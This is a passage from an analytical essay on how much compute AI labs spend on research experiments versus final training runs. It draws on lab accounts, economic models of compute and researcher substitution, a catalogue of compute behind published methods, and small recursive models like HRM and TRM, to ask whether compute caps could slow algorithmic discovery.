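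Here $u$ is the utilization, the fraction of a chip's rated speed that the run achieves. Denain and Wu assumed that the companies used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China, at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour, and that utilization in pre-training was 15% to 35%. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $2.2 million at 25% utilization and $2 an hour, and between $1.2 million and $5.6 million across the full range of assumptions. Because companies pay for compute some months before a model comes out, Denain and Wu matched each year of spending to the models released in the 12 months that began one quarter later.

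They also had to choose a utilization for reinforcement learning, the later phase in which a model learns by trial and error. The main text of their article gives a range of 5% to 20%, but the appendix gives 1% to 10%. The lower range would make final runs more expensive and raise their share of the total.

MiniMax's higher share for final runs depends largely on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, about the same as Z.ai's, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the experiments for Hailuo. Z.ai's reported total covers only compute it rented. If it also did research on its own machines, its share for final runs was below 12.3%.

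The OpenAI estimate involves more guesswork. Epoch AI started from press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024 and booked $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". The reports came from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were forecasts. Epoch AI assumed the research cost was spread over two years, which makes it $2 billion. It added this to the training cost because it didn't know how OpenAI separates the two, for a total of $5 billion in R&D compute. If the research cost was spread over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs would be about 8% of it.

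GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of OpenAI's spending on final runs. Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images of a data center in Arizona, that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The middle of these ranges gives about $390 million. The top of all three gives $1.2 billion, still under a quarter of $5 billion.

### Newer accounts

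More recent figures show rapid growth in total spending but don't separate final runs from other research. OpenAI's R&D expense, which includes salaries and compute, was $7.81 billion in 2024, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, which drew on audited accounts. If $5 billion of that was for compute, about $2.8 billion went to researchers and everything else. In 2025 the expense rose to $19.18 billion, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's main compute supplier, as TechSpot reported.

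Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving customers in 2025. It also puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the 2025 figure. Together, these estimates imply that OpenAI spent about $8 billion on R&D compute in 2025, somewhat less than the payments to Microsoft. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. Half of them, at 30% utilization, could do all the operations of GPT-4's training run in about 21 hours.

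Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before its stock-market listing. It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. Epoch AI puts the 2023 total at $433 million.

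This expense covers both serving customers and research, so it can't be used to calculate a discovery ratio. If Anthropic divided its compute between the two as OpenAI did in 2025, it spent almost $5 billion on R&D compute in three months, as much as OpenAI spent in all of 2024.

### What the other R&D compute is for

Besides final runs, R&D compute goes toward experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the company never releases. Many of the experiments are scaling tests, which clearly count as discovery. In these tests, developers train a series of small models to predict how a large one would perform.

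Compute spent on synthetic data is harder to classify. When a company uses an existing model to write training text for a new one, the compute is closer to production than to discovery. Finding out which kind of synthetic text works is discovery, but the accounts combine the two. An unreleased model that performed badly counts as discovery compute because it was a failed experiment, while one that works well and is used only to train smaller models had a final run of its own. Basic research is also hard to classify, because it may lead to a method that the company uses two years later or never.

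Nobody has published the proportions. If half of the remainder went to discovery, the ratios would fall to 4.7 at OpenAI, 1.7 at MiniMax and 3.6 at Z.ai.

Growth may also inflate the ratios, because a company that triples its compute every year does experiments this year for final runs that will be much larger than this year's. Denain and Wu's shift of one quarter partly corrects for this. If most experiments came a year before the final run they were for, and spending on final runs tripled in that year, OpenAI's ratio would be about 3 instead of 9.4.

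### Dollars and operations

These ratios are in dollars, and experiments probably get fewer operations per dollar than final runs. Engineers plan a final run carefully and keep its chips busy for months. During experiments, chips sit idle when jobs crash and while researchers look for bugs or read one result before starting the next test. Denain and Wu note this difference but don't measure it.

If final runs reach 25% utilization and experiments reach 10%, OpenAI's ratio falls from 9.4 in dollars to 3.8 in FLOP, and MiniMax's falls from 3.4 to 1.4. If we also assume that only half of the remainder is discovery, the ratios fall to 1.9 for OpenAI and 0.7 for MiniMax. The published spending is therefore consistent with discovery taking about as many operations as the final runs, or several times as many.

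The dollar figure is more useful when considering a limit on hardware, because a company has to obtain the GPUs in its research cluster even if they sometimes sit idle. A limit on total operations would not count the idle time.

Prices can also distort comparisons between years. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, says the company blamed its lower profit margin in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute bought at higher prices. So the jump in spending that quarter overstates how much more computing Anthropic did.

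### The $5.6 million model

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training DeepSeek-V3, a language model released in December 2024, took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, this comes to $5.576 million, far less than American companies were spending. The technical report states that this figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and ablation experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It became the best-known training cost in AI, and many people mistook it for the cost of developing the model.

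Some of that research was done for older models. For example, DeepSeek-V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek developed for the previous version to reduce the memory a model needs while generating text. If DeepSeek's ratio of total R&D compute to final-run compute was similar to the ratios at the other three companies, the R&D compute behind its $5.6 million run would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. DeepSeek has not published the actual figure.

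### What a follower saves

A company that starts from someone else's recipe should be able to skip much of the exploration. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2023 that copying takes only a few training runs, or just adjusting an existing model, while research requires many experiments and comparisons and so more compute.

Methods spread between companies when researchers change employers or talk to each other, and outsiders can work out a method from what a company publishes. For example, Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, using limited public information. Several companies had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing its first, o1. One of these, DeepSeek-R1, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train,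 compared with a very rough guess of 4 × 10^25 for o1.

Distillation also helps followers. DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller models from another developer. One with 32 billion parameters then scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. A version with 1.5 billion parameters got only 28.9%, so distillation works much less well for very small models. Epoch AI's author guesses that such distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs by a factor of several across a broad range of abilities, but probably not by a factor of ten.

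Denain and Wu reason that if followers skip exploration, final runs should take a larger share of their R&D compute. MiniMax's share, 22.6%, fits this prediction. Anthropic has accused the company of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai's share doesn't fit, since at 12.3% it is close to OpenAI's 9.6%. Three companies are too few to settle the question, especially since the difference between MiniMax and Z.ai nearly disappears when one family of video models is excluded.

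The share may not be a good test anyway, because copying can make both the final run and the experiments cheaper, and if both costs fall by the same factor, the share doesn't change. In absolute terms, the followers spent far less. OpenAI's R&D compute outside final runs cost about $4.5 billion, 41 times MiniMax's $109 million and 24 times Z.ai's $189 million. Copying can't account for the whole difference, because OpenAI was also developing stronger models and a wider range of them. Still, the figures show that a company can stay in the field on a small fraction of the leader's exploration budget while there is a leader to learn from. The first group to build a brain-like AGI would have no such leader, at least for the parts of the method that differ from LLMs.

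### Replacing experiments with researchers

Good researchers may need fewer experiments because they discard weak ideas before testing them and learn more from each run. If a laboratory can make up for a shortage of GPUs by hiring more people, or by using AI systems that choose experiments well, a limit on compute will slow it only a little. Otherwise, the extra staff will have to wait for the same GPUs.

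Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure which of these is true. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up progress without more chips. Their model of research is

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

$A$ is the quality of a company's algorithms and $\dot{A}$ the speed at which it improves. $K$ is the compute used for research and $L$ the labor. The exponent $\phi$ describes whether better algorithms make the next improvement easier or harder to find, $\lambda$ allows for duplicated effort when many people work in parallel, and $\theta$ is a constant. The function $F$ combines compute and labor into a single quantity of research effort:

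$$F(K,L) = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The weight $\gamma$ sets how much compute matters relative to labor. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one can replace the other. Economists call the two substitutes if $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At $\sigma = 0$, research needs compute and labor in fixed proportions, as a taxi company needs one driver per car, so more of one is useless without more of the other.

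Suppose a government cuts a laboratory's research compute by 90%, and compute and labor had equal weight before the cut. With $\sigma = 2.58$, the higher of Whitfill and Wu's two main estimates, research effort falls to 46% of its old level, and the laboratory can restore it by employing 2.5 times as many researchers as before. With $\sigma = 0.5$, effort can't rise above 20% of its old level no matter how many researchers the laboratory hires. With $\sigma = 0$, effort falls to 10% of its old level and hiring doesn't raise it.

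Nobody can observe $\sigma$ directly, so Whitfill and Wu inferred it from how companies respond to prices. A company that wants the most research for its money will use more compute per researcher when wages rise relative to the price of compute. In the model,

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

where $w$ is the wage and $r$ the price of compute. If wages double relative to compute, a company with $\sigma = 1$ will use twice as much compute per researcher, and one with $\sigma = 2$ four times as much. At $\sigma = 0$ nothing changes.

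The dataset contains 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers came from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't distinguish researchers from other employees. Wages came from DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources. Compute prices were the rental rates of the GPUs that each company was probably using.

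### Two models with opposite answers

The first version of the model gave $\sigma = 2.58$, which means that researchers and compute are good substitutes. The second gave $\sigma = -0.10$. A negative value makes no sense in this theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which researchers and compute would be perfect complements.

In the second version, what counts is how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company can run, instead of its total research compute:

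$$E = x\,\frac{K_{\text{res}}}{K_{\text{train}}}$$

$K_{\text{res}}$ is research compute, $K_{\text{train}}$ is training compute, and $x$ measures how well researchers can learn from smaller experiments. If an experiment a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, $x$ is 1,000.

Both versions use the same history. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies increased their compute per employee by even more than the price change. In the first version, this suggests that they were replacing people with compute. But final training runs grew so much that the price of one near-full-size experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as they would if the experiments were essential to researchers' work.

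The data are too weak to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no measurements of research compute ($K_{\text{res}}$), so they set it at one third of training compute ($K_{\text{train}}$) for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is especially damaging to the second version because it keeps the number of near-full-size experiments constant, and that number is one of the two inputs whose effects the model is used to estimate. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that the one-third estimate could be badly wrong.

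One third also looks very different from the later estimate for OpenAI, in which nine dollars went to other R&D compute for every dollar spent on final runs. The definitions differ, since OpenAI's own "training" category evidently includes much more than final runs. A wrong ratio would not distort the estimates of $\sigma$ if it were equally wrong everywhere, but it would if the true ratio changed as the companies grew.

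Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different data and assumptions:

| Version of the analysis | $\sigma$ with total research compute | $\sigma$ with near-full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Only DeepMind, which had the best wage data | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That overstates the similarity for the first version, because the estimate of 0.89 is below 1 and so implies weak complements instead of substitutes. The estimate of 1.49 has a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could also be below 1. The second version gives complements in every row, but each of those estimates has the same problem with research compute.

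In 2026, economists still treated it as an open question whether experimental compute would be a bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists it as a possible bottleneck if experimental compute and AI systems' abilities turn out to be strong complements. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves this kind of bottleneck out of its model and calls for research on it.

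### What researchers and companies report

People who develop large models describe compute as a constraint. Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, guessed on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in 2024 that work on Gemini, the company's main family of models, would go maybe five times faster with ten times as much compute. That would make compute very valuable, though with diminishing returns, but it doesn't show whether researchers could substitute for it. With equal weights on compute and researchers and $\sigma = 2.58$, which makes them substitutes, ten times as much compute raises research effort 4.6-fold, close to his guess. But a laboratory could gain as much if the two were complements and it had too few GPUs for its staff.

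Liang told 36Kr in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on shipping advanced chips to China, and that money had never been one. Anthropic also states in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that its ability to develop and improve models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Companies have legal reasons to list every possible risk in a prospectus, so this statement is weaker evidence than the spending itself.

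Some research at these companies reduces the amount of compute they need. Ted Moskovitz leads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, and in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* he describes its job as working out "how to turn compute into smarter models". The team tries to reduce uncertainty before the company commits compute to a large run. A team that can predict which large runs will fail needs fewer of them, though it usually has to do smaller runs to learn how to predict this.

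Epoch AI suggests that companies with little compute have more reason to take risks on unusual algorithms that might save a lot of it. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention is one result. But modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which had far more compute. They also had more money for researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in what the companies invented came from compute.

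These figures are for LLMs, where one full-size experiment can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If a method needed as little compute as Byrnes expects, about 2 × 10^22 FLOP per run, a laboratory with 1,000 H100s at 30% utilization could do about 470 full-size runs a year. Even if experiments and researchers were perfect complements, the laboratory would probably run out of good ideas to test before it ran out of compute. With only ten H100s, it could do about five full-size runs a year.

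## Compute used in the papers that introduced new methods

A company's accounts combine thousands of experiments into a single figure, so they don't show how much compute went into any one discovery. Published papers are more useful because researchers usually describe the models they trained and often the machines they used. In 2025, Barnett used such papers to estimate the compute behind 36 methods that developers of large language models have adopted.

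### The catalogue

Barnett listed pretraining methods used for two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and for the three earlier models they built on. Meta and DeepSeek had explained in detail how they trained the two models. He included methods that had been used in training even if other researchers rarely cited them. The list includes changes to the network's design, ways of preparing text, faster arithmetic and techniques for dividing a training run among many chips.

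For each method, he read the paper that introduced it, estimated the FLOP needed to train every model in the paper, including the ablations, and added them up. He recorded the hardware separately, as the combined rated speed of the chips. Many papers give too little detail for this, and 13 of the 36 entries have no hardware figure.

Nine of the 36 methods took a negligible number of FLOP to develop. Nearly all of these speed up a calculation without changing its result, so their inventors had to show that a few training steps ran faster but did not have to train a whole model to check that it still learned well.

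For the other 27 methods, the FLOP needed grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold (1.44 to 2.76). Computing per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so spending on the experiments behind a typical method must have nearly doubled annually. If the trends continue to 2028, the median method will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s.

Barnett then found that a compute cap equal to GPT-2's training compute would have allowed about half of the methods, as would a cap of eight H100s. He concluded that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

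These are very low limits. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 TPU v3 chips for a week. At their full rated speed, the chips would have done about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP. In the catalogue, 21 of the 36 entries are below that figure, including nine that used negligible compute. Of the 27 methods that took a measurable amount of training, only 12 are below it.

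### From one hour to five years

The entries differ enormously in size. The last column of this table assumes that the chips reach 30% of their rated speed.

| Method | Year | FLOP in the paper's experiments | Hardware, in H100s | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits text into tokens) | 2015 | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 | 1 hour |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 0.08 | 5 hours |
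| ZeRO (divides training among chips) | 2019 | Negligible | 50 | Too few chips |
| FlashAttention (calculates attention faster) | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 | 3 days |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | 1.56 × 10^23 | Not given | 2 years |
| Multi-token prediction (predicts several tokens at once) | 2024 | 3.85 × 10^23 | Not given | 5 years |

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the Transformer as a translation system in *Attention Is All You Need*. They trained their models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs, taking 12 hours for the smaller of their two main designs and 3.5 days for the larger. Barnett's total of 4 × 10^19 FLOP may be too low by a factor of two or more, because Vaswani and colleagues estimated that one run of the larger design used 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, and they trained it separately for two language pairs. The reported experiments still used less compute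 than one training run of Google's previous system, which took 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP to learn English–French translation, more than twice Barnett's total.

ZeRO needed so few operations because a method that doesn't change what a model learns needs only a short test. When many chips train one model, each normally keeps a copy of the same data, and ZeRO divides these data among the chips instead. In *ZeRO*, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) used 400 GPUs and models with over 100 billion parameters. The compute was "negligible" only in relative terms, since an hour at their system's speed of 15 × 10^15 FLOP/s comes to 5.4 × 10^19 FLOP, more than Barnett's whole total for the Transformer.

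A Transformer that is writing text stores a set of numbers for every earlier token. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores a compressed version and reconstructs the details when the model uses them, as *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) explains. The compression might lose something important, and the practical way to find out is to train models with and without it. The experiments used about 3,900 times as many FLOP as Barnett's total for the Transformer, and would have taken the machine that trained the Transformer 58 years.

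### Many-chip techniques and recent methods

Barnett's result for hardware depends heavily on methods like ZeRO. Of the 23 entries with a hardware figure, 10 used at least 8,000 trillion FLOP/s, about the capacity of eight H100s. Nine of these are techniques for training on many chips. The exception is FP8-LM, which trains models with less precise numbers. Nobody can properly test a technique for hundreds of chips on eight, but a group whose method trains on ten GPUs has little use for one. (ZeRO-Offload is a partial exception among the nine, since it also helps a single GPU train a model too big for its memory.)

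One more many-chip technique falls just under the limit. If we leave out all ten many-chip techniques, 12 of the other 13 entries with known hardware fit within eight H100s. By this count, a hardware cap would hardly have affected the kind of discovery that leads to training on a small cluster.

A cap at GPT-2's training compute would have excluded all eight of the catalogue's methods from 2024, although it would have allowed more than half of the catalogue as a whole. Seven of the eight used more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The other, a way of balancing work within a model, used 2.76 × 10^21 FLOP, slightly more than the chips that trained GPT-2 could have performed in the week of training.

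None of these eight entries lists the hardware, so they are missing from Barnett's count for the eight-H100 cap. Eight H100s at 30% utilization do about 7.6 × 10^22 FLOP a year. Six of the eight methods used more than that, so each would have taken more than a year under the cap.

Combining both corrections means leaving out the ten many-chip techniques and counting how many of the other 26 methods eight H100s could have handled within a year. They could have handled 18 of the 26, but only 2 of the 8 from 2024. This count considers only total FLOP, and some of the models might also have been too large for the memory of eight chips.

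The newest methods may not have needed so much more compute than the older ones. DeepSeek developed five of the eight, and a company preparing a very large training run has good reason to test each change on large models first. The published experiments for those five methods used about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP in total. The final run of DeepSeek-V3 used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, based on the GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported and assuming 30% utilization, so the experiments used 18% as much compute as that run. For a brain-like AI training run of the size Byrnes expects, 18% would be 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, or two weeks on ten H100s.

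### Reported, used and required compute

Barnett's totals leave out unpublished experiments. For example, Vaswani and colleagues credit one author with having "designed, implemented, tuned and evaluated countless model variants", but only some of those variants appear in their paper.

The totals are therefore a lower bound on the compute used, but not on the compute required. What we know is

$$C_{\text{reported}} \le C_{\text{used}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad C_{\text{required}} \le C_{\text{used}}$$

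and neither inequality tells us whether the required compute is above or below the reported compute. If a team reported a tenth of its experiments but could have made the discovery with a hundredth of them, the paper's total is ten times too high as an estimate of what a cap would have to block. If nearly all the failures were necessary, it is ten times too low.

An error of this size would have a limited effect on Barnett's conclusion. If every measurable total were ten times higher, a cap at GPT-2's level would have allowed 15 of the 36 methods instead of 21. If they were ten times lower, it would have allowed 25. The totals range from about 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP, so a tenfold change moves only a few of them across the cap.

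However, the gap between reported and used compute could be much larger than tenfold. The experiments in the catalogue, which covers a decade of methods, total about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, three quarters of it from 2024. That total is half the compute of DeepSeek-V3's final run. DeepSeek's five entries give a discovery ratio of only 0.18, whereas at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, R&D compute outside final runs cost 3.4 to 9.4 times as much as the final runs. Some of that difference comes from work other than discovery, and some probably comes from unpublished experiments.

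Checking a method after its introduction also takes compute. "Fill-in-the-middle", which trains a model to complete a gap in a text, appears twice in the catalogue. OpenAI's experiments took 6.55 × 10^22 FLOP, and DeepSeek later used another 8.64 × 10^22 FLOP to check that the method worked for its own models. For most other methods, Barnett's totals leave out both such checks and the earlier research that the method builds on. The Transformer, for example, built on byte-pair encoding and several established ways of keeping deep networks trainable.

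Other limits of the data are harder to correct for. The catalogue leaves out the many methods that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep secret, and these may have taken more compute to develop. It also leaves out everything after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models.

Researchers under a cap would use less compute for experiments, and Barnett adds that they might also turn to methods that need little compute to develop and are most useful for models that need little compute to train. If so, a strict cap could push research toward the methods that are hardest to control by limiting compute.

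### Small recursive models

In 2025, two small teams published designs from outside mainstream work on LLMs that needed very little compute. They are far from AGI, but they are examples of a search with small training runs. Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, released the first, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It has 27 million parameters in two networks, one of which updates its state several times for each update of the other. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, based this on brain areas that work at different speeds. An outer loop sends the result through both networks again, up to 16 times.

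The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) was trained from random weights on about 1,000 examples per task. It scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of colored-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from two or three examples.

Four months later, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, reduced the design to a single network with two layers and about 7 million parameters, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). Given a puzzle $x$, a current answer $y$ and a set of internal working values $z$, the network repeats two steps:

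$$z \leftarrow f(x, y, z)\ \text{ six times, then }\ y \leftarrow f(y, z)$$

TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. It solved 87.4% of Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus, compared with 55.0% for HRM. Much larger systems still scored higher on ARC-AGI. One built on the LLM Grok 4 had scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

Each of Jolicoeur-Martineau's ARC-AGI runs took about three days on four H100s, or about 3 × 10^20 FLOP at 30% utilization. At $2 per GPU-hour, a run would cost less than $600. A Sudoku run generally took less than 36 hours on a single L40S, a GPU a little over a third as fast as an H100. The results in the paper imply about 20 completed Sudoku runs, which together used at most about as much compute as one ARC-AGI run. Jolicoeur-Martineau also describes five ideas that failed, but doesn't say how many runs they took.

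Besides HRM, TRM depends on the Transformer, RMSNorm, SwiGLU, rotary position embeddings and AdamW, all of which are in Barnett's catalogue. The papers that introduced those five used only about 8.5 × 10^20 FLOP in total, about as much as three ARC-AGI runs.

A team that tested only on Sudoku would have chosen the wrong design for mazes and ARC-AGI-1. Replacing attention with a simpler layer raised the Sudoku score from 74.7% to 87.4%, but the simpler version solved no mazes, while the version with attention solved 85.3%. On ARC-AGI-1, the simpler version scored only 29.6%.

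### What made the small models work

Because these models take so little compute to train, other researchers could quickly test which parts mattered. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports the most thorough tests. HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles, and training and answering together took about nine hours and cost $148.50. The testers then replaced its two networks with an ordinary Transformer of the same size, which scored within about five percentage points of HRM without any tuning. The outer loop mattered far more, since one extra pass added 13 points and eight passes doubled the score of a single pass. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise found that the fast network alone did about as well as the full model.

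The part of HRM that Sapient borrowed from the brain therefore contributed little. This shows that researchers can find something that works, be wrong about why it works, and need more experiments to learn the real reason. The result doesn't count against brain-like AGI in general, because HRM copies only a loose idea about timing from the brain.

The small amount of compute also reflects how little these models learn. They train on a few hundred puzzles, which is a much smaller task than learning to do science or run a company. HRM receives an identification number for each puzzle and has to learn during training which rule goes with it, so it can't attempt a puzzle it has never seen. When ARC Prize trained it only on the worked examples from the puzzles it would later face, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% when it also trained on other puzzles. TRM works the same way. *Tiny Recursive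 Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that replacing the identification number with a blank or random one reduced TRM's accuracy to zero.

Comparing such models can take more runs than expected because their scores change a lot during training. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a recurrent Transformer without a hierarchy solved 51.4% of 500 Sudokus at its best point and 25.4% two rounds of training later. *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026) also found that which of two models did better depended on when the researchers measured them.

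### Results from 2026

*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) cites a variant that solves 99.90% of Sudoku-Extreme, up from 55.0% about a year and a half earlier. Jolicoeur-Martineau had tried merging the answer and the working values into one state, and accuracy fell from 87.4% to 71.9%. Glass and colleagues made the merged version work by updating different parts of the state at different speeds and reading the answer only from the slow parts. Jolicoeur-Martineau's result was correct for the version she tested, which had neither change. With the same number of parameters and the same compute, the new version beat TRM by 3.8 points on Sudoku-Extreme.

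Sapient also adapted HRM to language. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters in 1.9 days on 16 GPUs, for about $1,500 and 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP. It performs about as well as open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, which they estimate took 96 to 432 times as much compute.

Much of this gain came from changes other than the HRM design. The team trained only on instruction-response pairs, counted only errors in the response, and let the model read the whole instruction at once. An ordinary Transformer with the same changes and compute scored 53.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 60.7% for HRM-Text. Without the last two changes, the Transformer scored 40.6%.

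The paper's comparisons took 13 training runs and about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in total. Counting only these published experiments, the 12 other runs used about 12 times as much compute as the final run, a far higher ratio than DeepSeek's 0.18. The team could make most of the 12 about as large as the final run because the final run was so small. At the same price per FLOP, all 13 would have cost less than $20,000.

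They also turned up a problem that had not appeared on the puzzles. TRM's single shared network had beaten HRM on every puzzle benchmark, but each pass through it takes more compute than a pass through one of HRM's two smaller networks. At 1 billion parameters, the team had to cut TRM's repetitions to match HRM's compute, and training became unstable. At 0.6 billion parameters with the full number of repetitions, TRM trained normally and roughly matched an HRM of the same size, but used twice as much compute.

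## Whether small experiments can reveal a better method

A small experiment saves compute only if its result still holds at full size. If tests that use 1% of the final run's compute are reliable, researchers can test a hundred ideas with the compute of one final run. If a good idea shows no advantage until a test uses half the final run's compute, testing the same hundred ideas takes as much compute as 50 final runs.

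The usual measure of an improvement is its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method needs to match the new one. If the gain is the same at every scale, one small experiment can detect it. If the gain grows with scale, a small experiment may show little or no gain, and researchers may discard a method that would have been far better in a large run. Sholto Douglas said in his 2024 interview that changes can also help at small scale but hurt at larger ones, and that teams have to keep training big models partly to find out which trends hold.

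### Transformers against LSTMs

The estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which innovations were responsible. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one part at a time for its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error. Most swaps made little difference. Among changes to the design, the largest increase, 87%, came from returning the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a workable range, to their old position. An older way of encoding word order needed 44% more compute, an older activation function 17% more, and older schedules for the learning rate less than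 5% more.

The gains did not multiply either. Separate tests of four changes predicted a combined gain of 3.55×, but undoing all four at once showed a gain of only 1.33×. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform worse than in a Model T because the parts around it don't fit. A researcher who tests changes one at a time can therefore overestimate their gains, but testing every combination of four takes 16 runs.

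The LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time, was the leading design for language before the Transformer. At about 10^15 FLOP, roughly one second on an H100, the modern Transformer gained 7.9× over an LSTM. Including other researchers' estimates for better data, tokenizers and one more change to the architecture brought the total to 76×, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

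Much of the missing factor appeared when Gundlach and colleagues varied the amount of compute. They trained Transformers and LSTMs of between 1.6 million and about 29 million parameters and fitted a curve to each family:

$$L - L_{\infty} = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the prediction error, $L_{\infty}$ the part that no model can remove, $C$ the training compute and $A$ a constant. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's error fell faster as compute increased. Setting the two errors equal shows how the gain $g$ depends on the compute of the LSTM:

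$$g(C) \propto C^{\,1 - 0.067/0.093} \approx C^{\,0.28}$$

The gain grows by a factor of 1.9 with each tenfold increase in compute, from 7.9× at 10^15 FLOP to 29× at 10^17. The curves imply a gain of about 77× at the compute used for the first Transformer in 2017.

The total gain, extrapolated to the compute of 2023 models (about 10^22 FLOP), is 3,360×. The switch to the Transformer contributes 352×, a correction to the balance between model size and data 3.7×, and everything else 2.6×. Because these gains multiply, their shares are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. In an earlier version of the paper, which extrapolated to 2025, the share was 91%. For small models trained with 10^16 FLOP, algorithms improved perhaps 20-fold over the same decade, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give for hardware.

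The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, so small errors in the exponents can greatly change the result. Changing the difference between the exponents by 25%, while keeping the measured error at 10^16 FLOP fixed, gives totals from 485× to 35,860×. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that more thorough tuning might improve the LSTM.

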